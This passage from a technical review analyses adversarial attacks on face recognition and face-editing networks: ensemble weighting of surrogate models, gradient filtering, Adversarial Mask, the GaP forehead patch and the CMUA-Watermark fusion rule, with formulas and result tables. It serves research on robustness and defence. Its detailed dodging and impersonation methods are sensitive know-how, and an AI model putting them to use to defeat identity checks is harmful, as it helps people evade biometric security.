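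With a specified person as the target, the fooling rate was 80.03% to 84.94%. The article does not state its match threshold or exactly what counts as a success in this test. The rate may therefore include faces that only stopped matching their owner, which is a much weaker result than matching the target. If the faces did match the target, this would solve the problem that FACESEC left open, at least when the attacker has the network's gradients.

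The noise was also stronger than in the VGG-Face study. Zhou and colleagues report image quality as a signal-to-noise ratio, which converts to a σ of roughly 5.5 to 6.9 pixel levels for the specified-person perturbations. Li and colleagues counted only perturbations with a σ of at most 2. Their 2.28% and the newer 80% are therefore not directly comparable, and the two studies also used different networks and objectives.

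Visible patches have come closer to universal impersonation. *SAP-DIFF* (2025) tested patches made for a chosen target identity on 500 different faces and reported success rates of 73.00% to 99.20%. For dodging, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, built a universal greyscale forehead patch using only ArcFace's similarity scores, without its gradients. They report that it also deceived FaceNet, which was not used to make the patch. Both patches concentrate large changes in a small area, so neither result shows what a faint perturbation over the whole face can do. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) still described universal perturbations as harder to optimise and less successful than individual ones.

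Whole-image perturbations that work on many faces have not transferred well to other networks. Zhou and colleagues computed a dodging perturbation on each of three networks and tested each one on all three. Each cell gives the fooling rate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, then on CASIA-WebFace.

| Computed on | Tested on IResNet50 | Tested on MobileFaceNet | Tested on MobileNetV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
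| IResNet50 | 85.02% / 78.55% | 11.35% / 29.50% | 15.85% / 24.10% |
| MobileFaceNet | 42.73% / 57.25% | 80.94% / 80.38% | 35.14% / 55.15% |
| MobileNetV1 | 48.28% / 52.85% | 23.14% / 44.15% | 79.21% / 80.22% |

The perturbation from IResNet50 transferred worst. On MobileFaceNet it did no better than the random-noise baseline, which had rates of 23.16% and 30.25%, although that noise was several times stronger. Zhou and colleagues call their method deficient in the black-box setting and suspect that networks arrange their embeddings too differently for one perturbation to fit them all. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) also says that the difference between surrogate and target limits universal attacks. Adding more faces does not remove that difference if all the gradients still come from one network.

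## One perturbation for several recognition models

Attacks usually reduce their dependence on one network by computing the perturbation on several surrogates at once. Dong and colleagues reasoned that a pattern that fools several models may follow a direction to which all of them are vulnerable, and that an unknown model is then likely to be vulnerable too. Research on object classifiers mostly supports this reasoning. According to *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024), many studies have found that transfer improves with more surrogates and with more varied ones. It remains an open question whether to combine the surrogates' losses, their gradients, or the perturbations produced by running the attack to the end on each one.

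### Losses, gradients, signs and finished perturbations

For one photograph and two models with attack objectives J₁ and J₂, the table shows the perturbation that one full step produces under each choice. In the last row, δ₁ and δ₂ are the perturbations from two separate attacks.

| What the attack combines | Resulting perturbation |
|---|---|
| Losses | ε·sign(∇(J₁ + J₂)) |
| Raw gradients | ε·sign(∇J₁ + ∇J₂) |
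| Gradient signs | ε·(sign(∇J₁) + sign(∇J₂))/2 |
| Finished perturbations | (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |

Combining losses and combining raw gradients are equivalent, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. They stay equivalent over many steps if the attack computes every gradient at the same jointly perturbed image. Rescaling each gradient before adding breaks the equivalence, because it changes each model's weight in the sum.

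Combining signs, by contrast, discards the magnitudes, which cut the total gain from 11 to 6 in the four-pixel example. For a single step, averaging finished perturbations is the same as averaging signs, because each δ is ε times a sign pattern. With several steps the two differ, because each attack computes its later gradients at its own perturbed image, which doesn't include the changes from the attack on the other model.

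Averaging finished perturbations can weaken the attack even when the models don't conflict. Suppose one model responds only to the left half of the photograph and the other only to the right half. Each separate attack moves the pixels in its half by ε and leaves the rest alone. The average moves every pixel by only ε/2, so the attack loses half of its gain on each model. Using the sign of the summed gradients instead moves every pixel by the full ε and keeps the full gain on both models.

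Attacks on object classifiers can also combine models by averaging their predicted probabilities or their logits, the raw scores used to compute those probabilities. Dong and colleagues tried both and found that averaging logits worked better than averaging probabilities or losses. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) attributes this to the gradient sent back through each model, which also depends on the other models' outputs when logits are averaged. It ranks averaging losses last in efficiency, behind averaging probabilities, averaging logits and attacking one model at a time. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) also averages logits.

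This ranking is of limited use for face recognition. Logits can only be averaged if the models share a list of labels, and face models trained on different people do not. Averaging embeddings does not make sense either, because the third number in one model's embedding has no particular relation to the third number in another's. Joining the embeddings end to end works but adds nothing new, because if each of K embeddings has length one, the cosine similarity of two joined embeddings is exactly the average of the K separate similarities. That leaves the averaged loss, the lowest-ranked option for classifiers, as the natural choice for faces. *DiffAttack* (2026), which alters faces with an image-generating diffusion model, still uses a weighted sum of embedding distances over three surrogates.

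### More weight for the lagging surrogate

In *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2018) weighted each surrogate model according to whether the attack had already succeeded on it, instead of averaging the surrogates equally. They assumed an attacker who cannot send test images to the target and has to rely on surrogates alone, usually four. Each perturbation is made for one photograph, so it is shared across models but not across images.

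For impersonation, let cₖ be the cosine similarity that surrogate k computes between the perturbed photograph and the victim's. The combined gradient is

g = Σ (1 − cₖ)·gₖ / Σ (1 − cₖ),

where gₖ is the gradient of the cosine distance on surrogate k, multiplied by the length of that surrogate's embedding. The multiplication matters because the gradient of a cosine shrinks as the embedding gets longer. Without it, a model that happens to produce long embeddings would count for less.

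If four surrogates have similarities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, their weights are about 0.57, 0.21, 0.14 and 0.07. The surrogate with the lowest similarity gets more than half the weight, compared with a quarter under equal averaging. This weighting is a milder version of the hardest-face rule in FACESEC, applied to models instead of faces.

The rule works on gradients but amounts to a change of loss, because g is the gradient of the sum of the squared cosine distances, apart from the overall scale and the embedding-length factor. Squaring makes one distance of 0.8 count as much as sixteen distances of 0.2. In an equal average of plain distances, by contrast, a gain of 0.1 counts the same whether or not the surrogate already matches.

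The weighting limits interference by giving less weight to surrogates that the attack already fools. This may make the attack somewhat weaker on the easy surrogates, and a surrogate that it can never fool keeps the largest weight throughout. The search also stops once the average similarity reaches 0.8, so it can end without success on the hardest surrogate, for example with similarities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.35.

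### Dropping the disputed pixels

Tang and colleagues then set some entries of the combined gradient to zero. For each pixel value, they compute the mean p and the standard deviation q of the surrogates' gradient entries. The entry becomes zero if

p²/q ≤ 0.3·p_max,

where p_max is the largest mean at any pixel. The ratio is low when the surrogates disagree or when the mean is small. Suppose that p_max is 4, so the bar is 1.2.

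| Entries on four surrogates | p | q | p²/q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 4, 2 | 3 | 0.71 | 12.7 | kept |
| 5, −3, 4, −2 | 1 | 3.54 | 0.28 | set to zero |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.72 | set to zero |

In the second row, the average is positive only because two large positive entries slightly outweigh two negative ones. A fifth model's entry could easily have either sign, so changing that pixel would enlarge the perturbation with little chance of helping against an unseen target model. In the third row, all four surrogates agree on the direction, but the filter drops the pixel because changing it has so little effect.

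Whether zeroing the disputed pixels helps depends on how the attack limits the perturbation. Tang and colleagues penalised its Euclidean length, so leaving one pixel unchanged makes room for larger changes elsewhere. A per-pixel limit allows no such trade. In the four-pixel example, zeroing the two disputed pixels would lose 5 of the 11 units of total gain on the known models, and better transfer to unknown models would have to make up for that loss.

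Neither step adds much computation, because the attack needs the embeddings and gradients anyway. Most of the computation goes into training the surrogates and computing a gradient on each one at every iteration, for up to 1,000 iterations at each size limit.

### The comparison with plain averaging

Tang and colleagues first tested an equally weighted sum of losses. They drew their training sets from about four million photographs. Their main test used four surrogates, each trained on 600,000 photographs, against a target with the same 101-layer design trained on 1.9 million. The people in the test photographs also appeared in the training data of both the surrogates and the target, which a real attacker could not count on.

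| Attack | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sum, ordinary surrogates | 81.2% | 17.5% |
| Weighted and filtered gradients, specially trained surrogates | 89.6% | 49.8% |

The improvement in impersonation is large, but the table doesn't show that weighting or filtering caused it. For the second row, the researchers had also retrained the surrogates on extra photographs of the attacker and the victim. They blended these photographs into intermediate images and trained each surrogate to make its embedding distances grow in proportion to the blend. They also changed the search procedure and took the impersonation pairs from only ten attacker–victim combinations. They write that the weighted and filtered gradient outperformed the plain average, but publish no run in which only the gradient rule changes.

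Their other measurements suggest that the surrogates themselves mattered a great deal. With the equal sum and four 101-layer surrogates, impersonation of the same target succeeded in 7.1% of cases when each surrogate was trained on 60,000 photographs, 17.5% with 600,000 and 25.2% with 1.9 million. Against a target trained on four million photographs, the researchers increased the number of small surrogates instead.

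| Surrogates trained on 60,000 photographs each | Impersonation |
|---|---|
| 4, equal sum | 7.2% |
| 8, equal sum | 12.7% |
| 16, equal sum | 16.5% |
| 4, specially trained, with the new gradient rule | 23.2% |

The first four extra surrogates added 5.5 percentage points, and the next eight added only 3.8. Each surrogate took nine hours to train on an eight-GPU server, so training sixteen took about 144 hours, and they still did worse than four specially trained ones. However, the attacker has to repeat the special training for each new victim.

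The size of the perturbation mattered about as much as the choice of attack. When the researchers limited the Euclidean change to 20 on their scale, the old attack impersonated the target in 21.8% of cases and the new one in 51.3%. Raising the limit to 30 increased the old attack's success rate to 49.5%, close to the new attack's rate at 20.

### Other weighting rules, tested on object classifiers

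Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, come closer to testing the weighting alone. They looked for the smallest change to one image that would make every classifier in a set give the same wrong label. One version of their algorithm always works on the model with the largest remaining gap, and another moves the image in an average direction weighted by the gaps. To make the gaps comparable across models, they divide each one by the length of that model's gradient, which estimates how far the image still has to move.

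With three small networks, the hardest-first version took 25.9 iterations on average and the weighted version 16.9. With six networks, they took 57.9 and 26.9. All the attacks succeeded, but larger sets needed larger perturbations. The iteration counts support gap weighting over working on one model at a time. They provide less evidence on how gap weighting compares with equal weighting, which the researchers did not try, and none on how the perturbations affect unseen models.

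A more recent rule almost reverses the priority. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, give more weight to a surrogate whose gradient also works on the others. At every step, they make a trial move along the sign of each surrogate's gradient and measure the resulting loss on all surrogates. Surrogate i receives the score

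ρᵢ = β · average over k ≠ i of (sₖᵢ / sₖₖ),

where sₖᵢ is the loss of model k after model i's trial move, and β is 10. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. It exaggerates differences: if three surrogates have average ratios of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, their weights are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

Tang and colleagues' method would probably give an outlier among the surrogates a high weight, because the attack is failing on it, while Chen and colleagues' method would probably give it a low weight, because its gradient doesn't help against the other surrogates. Which weighting is better depends on whether the unseen target resembles the outlier or the majority, which the attacker doesn't know.

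Chen and colleagues also filter out disputed pixels, but they tolerate mild disagreement. They compare the surrogates' gradients across each pixel's colour channels and drop the pixel only if the average cosine similarity is −0.3 or lower. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, their attack succeeded on unseen models over 15% more often on average than the method of *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021), which reduces the variation among surrogate gradients. That method had improved on equal averaging by about 3%. The trial moves add a lot of computation, since four surrogates require sixteen extra evaluations per step.

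None of these classifier results involves faces, and they may not carry over to every network design. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) found that ensemble attacks did consistently well against convolutional networks, the type used in most face recognition studies, but transferred less consistently to transformers, a newer design.

### Adversarial Mask: one pattern over many faces and models

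In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) optimised one pattern over faces and models together. The pattern covers a fabric face mask and is designed for dodging. Software uses a three-dimensional reconstruction of the face to draw the mask onto each training photograph, randomly varying the mask's position, brightness and noise. Every stage of the drawing is differentiable, so gradients can be computed for the pattern's colours.

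Let M be the pattern, and let S(M) be the cosine similarity between the masked face and the same person's reference embedding, averaged over training faces, random variations and models. The objective is

minimise over M: (S(M) + 1)/2 + 0.1·TV(M),

where TV, for total variation, penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels. The fraction moves the similarity from the range −1 to 1 into the range 0 to 1, to match the penalty. Models enter only through the equal average in S, so this is loss averaging in its plainest form, and it takes no account of any model's match threshold. The attack also differs from a faint perturbation in having no budget ε. The pattern can take any colour, though only in the area of the mask.

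Zolfi and colleagues trained their patterns on five photographs each of 100 people and tested them on 200 people from each of three collections. They used nine ResNets: four with 18, 34, 50 and 100 layers trained with the ArcFace loss, four of the same depths trained with CosFace, and one with 100 layers trained with MagFace. These losses are different formulas for training a network to keep different people's embeddings apart. The average similarity was about 0.7 for unmasked faces and, in a preliminary test, 0.547 for faces in an ordinary blue mask. Lower values in the next table mean stronger dodging.

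| Pattern trained on | Tested on | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, 100 layers | the same network | about 0.1 |
| | the same network, CelebA faces | 0.128 |
| | the same network, MS-Celeb faces | 0.114 |
| | ArcFace, 50 layers | 0.168 |
| | ArcFace, 34 layers | 0.182 |
| | ArcFace, 18 layers | 0.282 |
| MagFace, 100 layers | the same network | 0.065 |
| | CosFace, 100 layers | 0.200 |
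| | ArcFace, 100 layers | 0.255 |

Differences between models weakened this pattern more than differences between faces. Moving to another collection of faces raised the similarity by only 0.01 to 0.03. A pattern trained only on men reached a similarity of 0.097 on women, and one trained only on women reached 0.145 on men. Even a pattern made for one particular person was only about 0.1 better than the universal one. Changing the network raised the similarity by 0.07 to 0.19, and the increase grew with the difference in depth.

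The MagFace pattern had the strongest effect on its own network and transferred poorly to the other two. Zolfi and colleagues suggest this may be because its colours were quite different from those of the ArcFace and CosFace patterns. The MagFace network also seems to have come from a separate release, so it may differ from the other two in more than its training loss.

Zolfi and colleagues then trained a pattern on all the models together. On any one model, it did not beat the pattern trained on that model alone, but it did better over all the models combined. The objectives more or less guarantee both results, although the colour penalty complicates this slightly. A pattern trained on one network has the lowest similarity that the search can find on that network, so a pattern trained on several networks can at best equal it there. If the search works, no single-network pattern can have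 a lower average similarity over the whole set than the pattern trained on all of them. The same ordering also held for people outside the training set, which the objectives do not guarantee.

A joint pattern gives up some peak effect on one network to cover several. The 100-layer ArcFace pattern averages about 0.18 over the four depths, with a best value of about 0.1 and a worst of 0.282. A hypothetical joint pattern that reached 0.15 on all four would lose 0.05 on the best network and gain 0.13 on the worst. In a later test with printed masks, the match threshold was 0.38. If the other networks have similar thresholds, an average of 0.282 probably leaves a fair number of individual photographs above the threshold, while 0.15 leaves fewer. The loss from 0.1 to 0.15 would change few decisions. An attacker who knows the target should still train on that network alone.

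Zolfi and colleagues tested the joint pattern on the networks used to train it, so its advantage is not evidence of cross-model transfer. The single-network patterns do provide such evidence, but all nine networks are ResNets. In the printed-mask test with 30 participants, a pattern trained on one ArcFace network had a similar effect on networks not used to train it.

### What several surrogates add on an unseen model

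*ReFace* (Hussain, Huster and colleagues, 2022) tested joint training on face recognition models that were not used in the training. It trained a neural network to generate a separate perturbation for each photograph, so the method has no single fixed pattern. Like Adversarial Mask, it combines surrogate models by averaging their cosine distances with equal weight. The perturbation budget was 0.03 on a 0–1 scale, or about 8 pixel levels.

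Each cell below shows how often a recognition model still picked the right person from a gallery of 100, so lower values mean a more successful attack. The surrogates are ResNets. The first unseen model differs from them in training loss, and the second in architecture.

| Generator trained on | Its own surrogates | Unseen ResNet, other loss | Unseen Inception network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82–84% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
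| One ResNet | 0.0% | 12.6% | 43.5% |
| Six ResNets | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5.3% |

Joint training barely weakened the attack on the surrogates and made it much stronger on other models. The small loss is clearer in another measure, the probability that a same-person pair scores higher than a pair of strangers, which the attacker wants to push towards 0. With six ResNets instead of one, this probability rose from 0.03 to 0.07 on the surrogates and fell from 0.87 to 0.35 on the Inception network.

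According to Hussain and colleagues, the six ResNets differed only in their random starting weights. Using them together still made the perturbations much less specific to any single network, so surrogates can be useful even when they share a design. But the result may overstate how well a single pattern shared across faces would work, because a generator can resolve conflicts between models separately for each face, which a fixed pattern cannot do. In the same study, fixed universal perturbations were less effective than generated ones of equal size.

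### GaP: one source model and a restricted pattern

Kaznacheev and colleagues developed their forehead patch, GaP ("Gaussian Patch"), using ArcFace as the only surrogate. The patch has to be grey and symmetrical. The search starts from a blank patch, and in each round it tries about 32 random soft-edged blobs and keeps the one that lowers ArcFace's similarity scores most. It restarts from a blank patch at regular intervals and saves the best patch found so far.

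The objective is the sum of four similarities, between each of two patched photographs of one person and each of the two originals. The paper calls the patch universal, but the published procedure uses photographs of only one person. The paper does not make clear whether all test faces wore the same patch or each person had their own, so the rates below may overstate how well one patch works across people.

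Kaznacheev and colleagues compared the patch with a plain grey rectangle and with a piece of another person's forehead. The table gives dodging success on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

| Patch | ArcFace (source) | FaceNet (unseen) | SphereFace (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

On CelebA, GaP succeeded in 69.0% of cases on ArcFace, the model it was optimised on, and 86.9% on FaceNet, which it had not seen. The other rows suggest that much of the FaceNet rate comes from replacing the forehead rather than from the optimisation transferring. FaceNet already fails on 68.2% of faces when the forehead is swapped for another person's without any optimisation, and optimising on ArcFace added only 18.7 percentage points to that.

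The restrictions on the pattern account for most of those 18 points. When Kaznacheev and colleagues allowed colour, success on FaceNet fell to 58.2%, below that of the borrowed forehead. It was about the same as the borrowed forehead's without symmetry (68.5%) or without restarts (68.7%). Success on ArcFace also fell, to between 58.0% and 70.1%. Allowing colour or asymmetry only adds to the patterns the search can choose from, so a perfect search would have done at least as well on its own objective. The restrictions probably helped by making good patterns easier to find, and perhaps by excluding patterns that suit only ArcFace.

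Kaznacheev and colleagues also filmed ten people wearing a printed patch. FaceNet misidentified them in 92.0% to 99.4% of frames and ArcFace in 63.4% to 71.6%, the same order as in the digital test. The researchers give no error rates for the same people without the patch or with a plain one, so the films don't show how much of FaceNet's error comes from transfer and how much from its sensitivity to a covered forehead. They list two limitations, that they had only ten participants and that they validated transfer only between ArcFace and FaceNet. The SphereFace result adds a third model, but only in the digital test, where even the grey rectangle fooled it on 29.4% of faces.

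## Averaging signs and fusing models with a decay factor

The best-documented rule for fusing perturbations from several models comes from research on face editing, so it targets image generators, not recognition models. *CMUA-Watermark* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a watermark meant to protect photographs from deepfake networks, which redraw a face with different hair, a different age or added glasses. The watermark is a faint perturbation that people add to a photograph before sharing it. If someone later runs the photograph through an editing network, the result is visibly distorted. The same perturbation has to work on any face and against four networks (CMUA stands for "cross-model universal adversarial"), so perturbations computed for different faces or different models can interfere with each other.

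A face editor outputs another picture. Write G(x) for the edited version of photograph x and W for the watermark. The attack maximises

J(W) = Σ MSE(G(xᵢ), G(xᵢ + W)),

where the sum runs over the training faces, MSE is the mean squared difference between two pictures, and no entry of W may exceed the budget ε.

For a recognition model, an embedding distance would replace the output difference. Dodging would use ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ + W)‖², and impersonation would use minus the squared distance to the chosen person's embedding. The rest of the algorithm could stay the same because it uses only the gradient signs of J. The success rates would not carry over, because the attack on an editor succeeds once the picture differs enough in the edited area, whereas dodging succeeds only if the embedding distance crosses the match threshold.

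### From a batch of faces to one watermark

The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of faces and add the running watermark W to each.
2. For the current model, compute the gradient of J for every face, take its signs, and average the signs over the batch.
3. Move along this average in small steps, as in the iterative method, and clip to the budget. Call the result P.
4. Mix P into the running watermark: W ← αW + (1−α)P.
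5. Pass W to the next model with the same faces. After the last model, take the next batch.

Here α is the fusion decay, the weight that the running watermark keeps at each mix.

Huang and colleagues used 128 training faces and a final batch size of 64, which gives two batches. With four models, the algorithm makes only eight mixes if it goes through the faces once, as its listing indicates.

Averaging the signs in step 2 measures how much the faces agree. If raising a pixel's value helps on 48 of 64 faces and hurts on the other 16, the average is (48 − 16)/64 = 0.5. It is 1 if all the faces agree and 0 if they split evenly. Where the signs are effectively random, the average of n signs is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.25 for 16 faces and 0.125 for 64. A larger batch therefore reduces the changes that suit only a few faces, while changes that suit nearly all faces stay at almost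 full strength. In an earlier version of the paper, in which Huang and colleagues used three editors, example pictures for several batch sizes show that the edited faces get worse as the batch grows.

The average again ignores how much each face stands to gain, and how much this matters depends on the step size. With ε = 0.05, the value that Huang and colleagues recommend, and ten steps of 0.01, a pixel with a steady average of 0.5 reaches the limit of 0.05, but one with 0.125 moves only 0.0125. These small steps preserve the difference in agreement between the two pixels. With steps of 0.1, both pixels reach the limit, the first in one step and the second in four, so that difference is lost and the average acts as a majority vote.

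The paper's text describes averaging the signs at every step, while its listing runs a separate attack for each face and averages the finished perturbations. The two methods are equivalent for one step that stays within the budget. Over several steps they can differ, because each separate attack computes its later gradients at its own perturbed photograph.

### How much weight each model gets

The effect of α depends on what P contains. Suppose first that P is independent of the running watermark, so that each model contributes a fresh perturbation, and that the first one starts the sequence. After three models,

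W = α²P₁ + α(1−α)P₂ + (1−α)P₃.

At α = 0.5, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, so the last model has the most weight. At α = 0.9, they are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10, so the first model has by far the most. The first model outweighs the last when α² is greater than 1−α, which happens above α ≈ 0.62. No constant α gives all three models equal weight, because α would have to rise from 1/2 at the first mix to 2/3 at the second.

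The other possibility is that P already contains the running watermark. The attack on each model starts from x + W, so if P is the whole difference between the final image and the clean photograph, then P = W + Δ, where Δ is what this model's attack has added. The mixing rule becomes

αW + (1−α)(W + Δ) = W + (1−α)Δ.

Adding a new model then doesn't reduce the contribution of earlier ones. The decay only scales down each addition, which a smaller step size could also do, at least until clipping takes effect. If the sequence starts with the first P, that P is used at full strength, while all later additions are scaled by 1−α.

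Huang and colleagues give another set of weights when they analyse the combined update. For m models, they multiply the step of model i by α^(m−i), so the weights for three models are α², α and 1. The table compares these sets of weights, each scaled to sum to 1.

| Assumption | First, second and third model at α = 0.5 | First, second and third model at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| P independent of W, first P starts the sequence | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.81, 0.09, 0.10 |
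| Weights α^(m−i) from the paper | 0.14, 0.29, 0.57 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.37 |
| P = W + Δ, first P starts the sequence | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 |
| P = W + Δ, W starts at zero | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The paper's weights always favour the last model. They have the proportions that independent perturbations would have if W started at zero, but the printed mixing rule starts with the first model's perturbation, and the listing starts with a random W. The equations also support both views of whether P contains W. The listing passes W into each attack, and the earlier version describes P as the perturbation of the clean image, which suggests that P contains W. But the weights α^(m−i) only make sense if the earlier models are discounted each time a new one is added.

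The listing printed in the earlier version keeps only the last signed step of each attack, which has a size of 0.01. If the watermark W starts at zero, repeated mixing could never push any of its pixels beyond 0.01, so the listing probably simplifies what the researchers ran.

The number of batches matters too. With independent perturbations and four models, each model accumulates the following weights over one pass through the 128 faces.

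| Setting | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, two batches of 64 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| α = 0.5, eight batches of 16 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| α = 0.9, two batches of 64 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| α = 0.9, eight batches of 16 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

When the decay factor α is high, the first model's advantage comes from the very first perturbation and fades as more perturbations are mixed in. Huang and colleagues chose their step sizes using batches of 16, then computed the final watermark with batches of 64. If α was high and the perturbations were independent, they would have tuned the step sizes for nearly equal weights and then applied them with very unequal ones. The paper's main text does not give α.

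### Clipping and the order of the models

Clipping can restore the discount even when P contains W. Suppose that ε = 0.05, α = 0.9, and the first model's attack has raised the perturbation at one pixel to +0.05, while the second model's attack lowers it. If the second attack takes ten steps of 0.001, P is 0.04 and the mix gives 0.049. If its steps are large enough to reach the opposite limit, P is −0.05 and the mix gives 0.04. In the second case, P no longer depends on W, so the first model's contribution shrinks by the factor α. The two views of P therefore lead to the same result once every attack reaches the limit.

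The order of the models also affects the point at which the algorithm computes each gradient. The gradient vanishes at W = 0, as it does in dodging when the reference is the photograph under attack. A random start avoids this, but near the clean image W and −W change the output by about the same amount, so which of these opposite directions the first model's update follows is largely a matter of chance. Passing W on lets the next model's update follow a compatible direction.

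A three-pixel example shows the benefit of starting the second attack from the first one's result. Suppose one editor's output changes by w₁ + w₂ + w₃ and another's by w₁ + w₂ − w₃, and only the size of the change matters. With a budget of 1 per pixel, the best perturbation is (1, 1, 1) or its negative for the first editor, and (1, 1, −1) or its negative for the second. If the attack on the second editor starts from (1, 1, 1), it reaches (1, 1, −1), because the starting point already changes the output by +1 and following the gradient increases that change. The average of the two perturbations is (1, 1, 0), which changes each output by 2. Separate random starts could instead produce (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), whose average, (0, 0, 1), changes each output by only 1.

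The example would work just as well with the editors in the opposite order. In a real network, the gradient changes from point to point, so starting with another model can produce a different watermark, much as reordering the images produced different universal perturbations for GoogLeNet. Neither order is necessarily stronger. The ablation in the later version of the paper, which removes one part of the method at a time, does not test a different model order.

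### Why each model needs its own step size

Once the algorithm takes signs, an editor that barely responds to W produces a step as large as one that responds strongly. Huang and colleagues say the Euclidean length of a sign pattern is about 1. It is actually √n for n non-zero entries, or 194 for a colour crop of 112 × 112 pixels, but their argument depends only on this length being the same for every gradient. With the decay fixed, the step size aᵢ determines how far model i moves the watermark.

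In the four-pixel example, models A and B have the gradients (4, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, 2, 2, −3). The combined step is the sum of their sign patterns, weighted by different step sizes, a_A and a_B.

| Step sizes a_A, a_B | Combined step | Gain on A | Gain on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | (0.2, 1, 1, 0.2) | 3 | 3.2 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | (0.5, 1, 1, 0.5) | 4.5 | 2 |

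If each model needs a gain of 3, equal steps fail on A, steps of 0.6 and 0.4 succeed on both, and steps of 0.75 and 0.25 fail on B. When the steps sum to 1, both succeed only if a_A is in the narrow range from 0.6 to 0.625. Better step sizes also can't recover all the information lost by taking signs. Because one step size applies to all of a model's pixels, the first and last pixels always move by the same amount in the same direction. Using the sign of the summed gradients moves them in opposite directions and gives gains of 5 on A and 6 on B.

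Huang and colleagues search for the step sizes with the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a general method for choosing settings when each trial is expensive. It works as follows:

1. Build a watermark with some choice of step sizes and measure its success rate.
2. Divide the trials so far into a good group and the rest.
3. Estimate how densely each group covers the range of step sizes, with ℓ(a) for the good group and g(a) for the rest.
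4. Try next a choice where ℓ is high compared with g.

The score for a new choice is proportional to

1 / (γ + (1−γ)·g(a)/ℓ(a)),

where γ is the share of trials in the good group. With γ = 0.2, a choice where ℓ is three times g scores about 2.1, and one where g is three times ℓ scores about 0.38. The method therefore concentrates on promising regions without needing a gradient with respect to the step sizes.

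The search ran for up to 1,000 iterations, with each model's step ranging from 0 to 10 in units the paper does not give. If the units are ε, most of the range lets a pixel jump from one limit of the budget to the other in a single step. If 10 instead means ten times the earlier version's step of 0.01, the top of the range still allows such a jump at ε = 0.05. The search may therefore also have determined how close the sign average came to a majority vote and how much clipping reduced the influence of earlier models.

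This method fixes each model's influence before the final run. Tang and colleagues instead adjust the model weights during an attack, according to which surrogate is lagging. Fixed step sizes make sense for a universal watermark because the attacker searches for them once and reuses the result on every photograph. But the search measures success only on the known editors, so it does not specifically select for step sizes that help against an unseen one.

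### Results on four face editors

StarGAN and AGGAN each change hair colour, gender and age. AttGAN handles up to fourteen attributes, and HiSD adds glasses. The 128 training faces were the first 128 in the test set of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Huang and colleagues tested the watermark on all 19,962 faces in that set, so only 0.6% of the test faces had been used in training. They also tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) without further training.

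They changed how success is measured. Earlier work counted a photograph as protected if the perturbation changed the edited picture by more than 0.05, averaged over the whole image. Suppose an edit adds glasses that cover 5% of the picture, and the perturbation causes a difference of 0.4 only there. The average is 0.02, so the photograph counts as unprotected under the earlier rule, even though the glasses are badly distorted. The new measure averages only over pixels that the edit changes by more than 0.5 and keeps the threshold of 0.05.

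The last column below gives the share of edited CelebA faces that a liveness detector rated as real with confidence above 0.99, without and with the watermark. A liveness detector is a network that judges whether a picture shows a real person.

| Editor | Success, CelebA | Success, LFW | Average distortion, CelebA | Edited faces rated real, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.20 | 66.26% → 20.61% |
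| AGGAN | 99.88% | 99.99% | 0.13 | 65.88% → 55.52% |
| AttGAN | 87.08% | 94.07% | 0.05 | 55.13% → 28.05% |
| HiSD | 99.87% | 98.13% | 0.11 | 63.30% → 3.94% |

Cross-image transfer is very good by this measure. The success rate against AttGAN was higher on LFW than on the dataset the training faces came from, and success rates on 100 faces from films ranged from 95.82% to 100%.

The AttGAN rate depends heavily on the threshold. Average distortion on CelebA was 0.05 after rounding, so most of the 87% must have passed only narrowly, and a slightly stricter threshold could have produced a much lower rate. The measure can also count a face as protected when the fake is still convincing. With AGGAN, the watermark succeeded on nearly every face, yet the liveness detector rated more than half of the edited faces as real.

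Liveness detection also has little to do with recognition, because it checks whether a face is real, not whose it is. In a demonstration with two social media apps, some StarGAN fakes passed the apps' liveness checks, while fakes made from watermarked photographs did not. None of these tests measures whether the watermark makes a face match or fail to match another photograph.

### How much the editors interfere

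The earlier version of the paper has the clearest measurements of interference, from a test in which Huang and colleagues computed a separate watermark on each of three editors and compared them with a joint one. The table gives the success rate on CelebA under the older whole-image measure, followed by the average distortion.

| Watermark computed on | StarGAN | AGGAN | AttGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
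| StarGAN | 100%, 1.048 | 42.13%, 0.054 | 0%, 0.000 |
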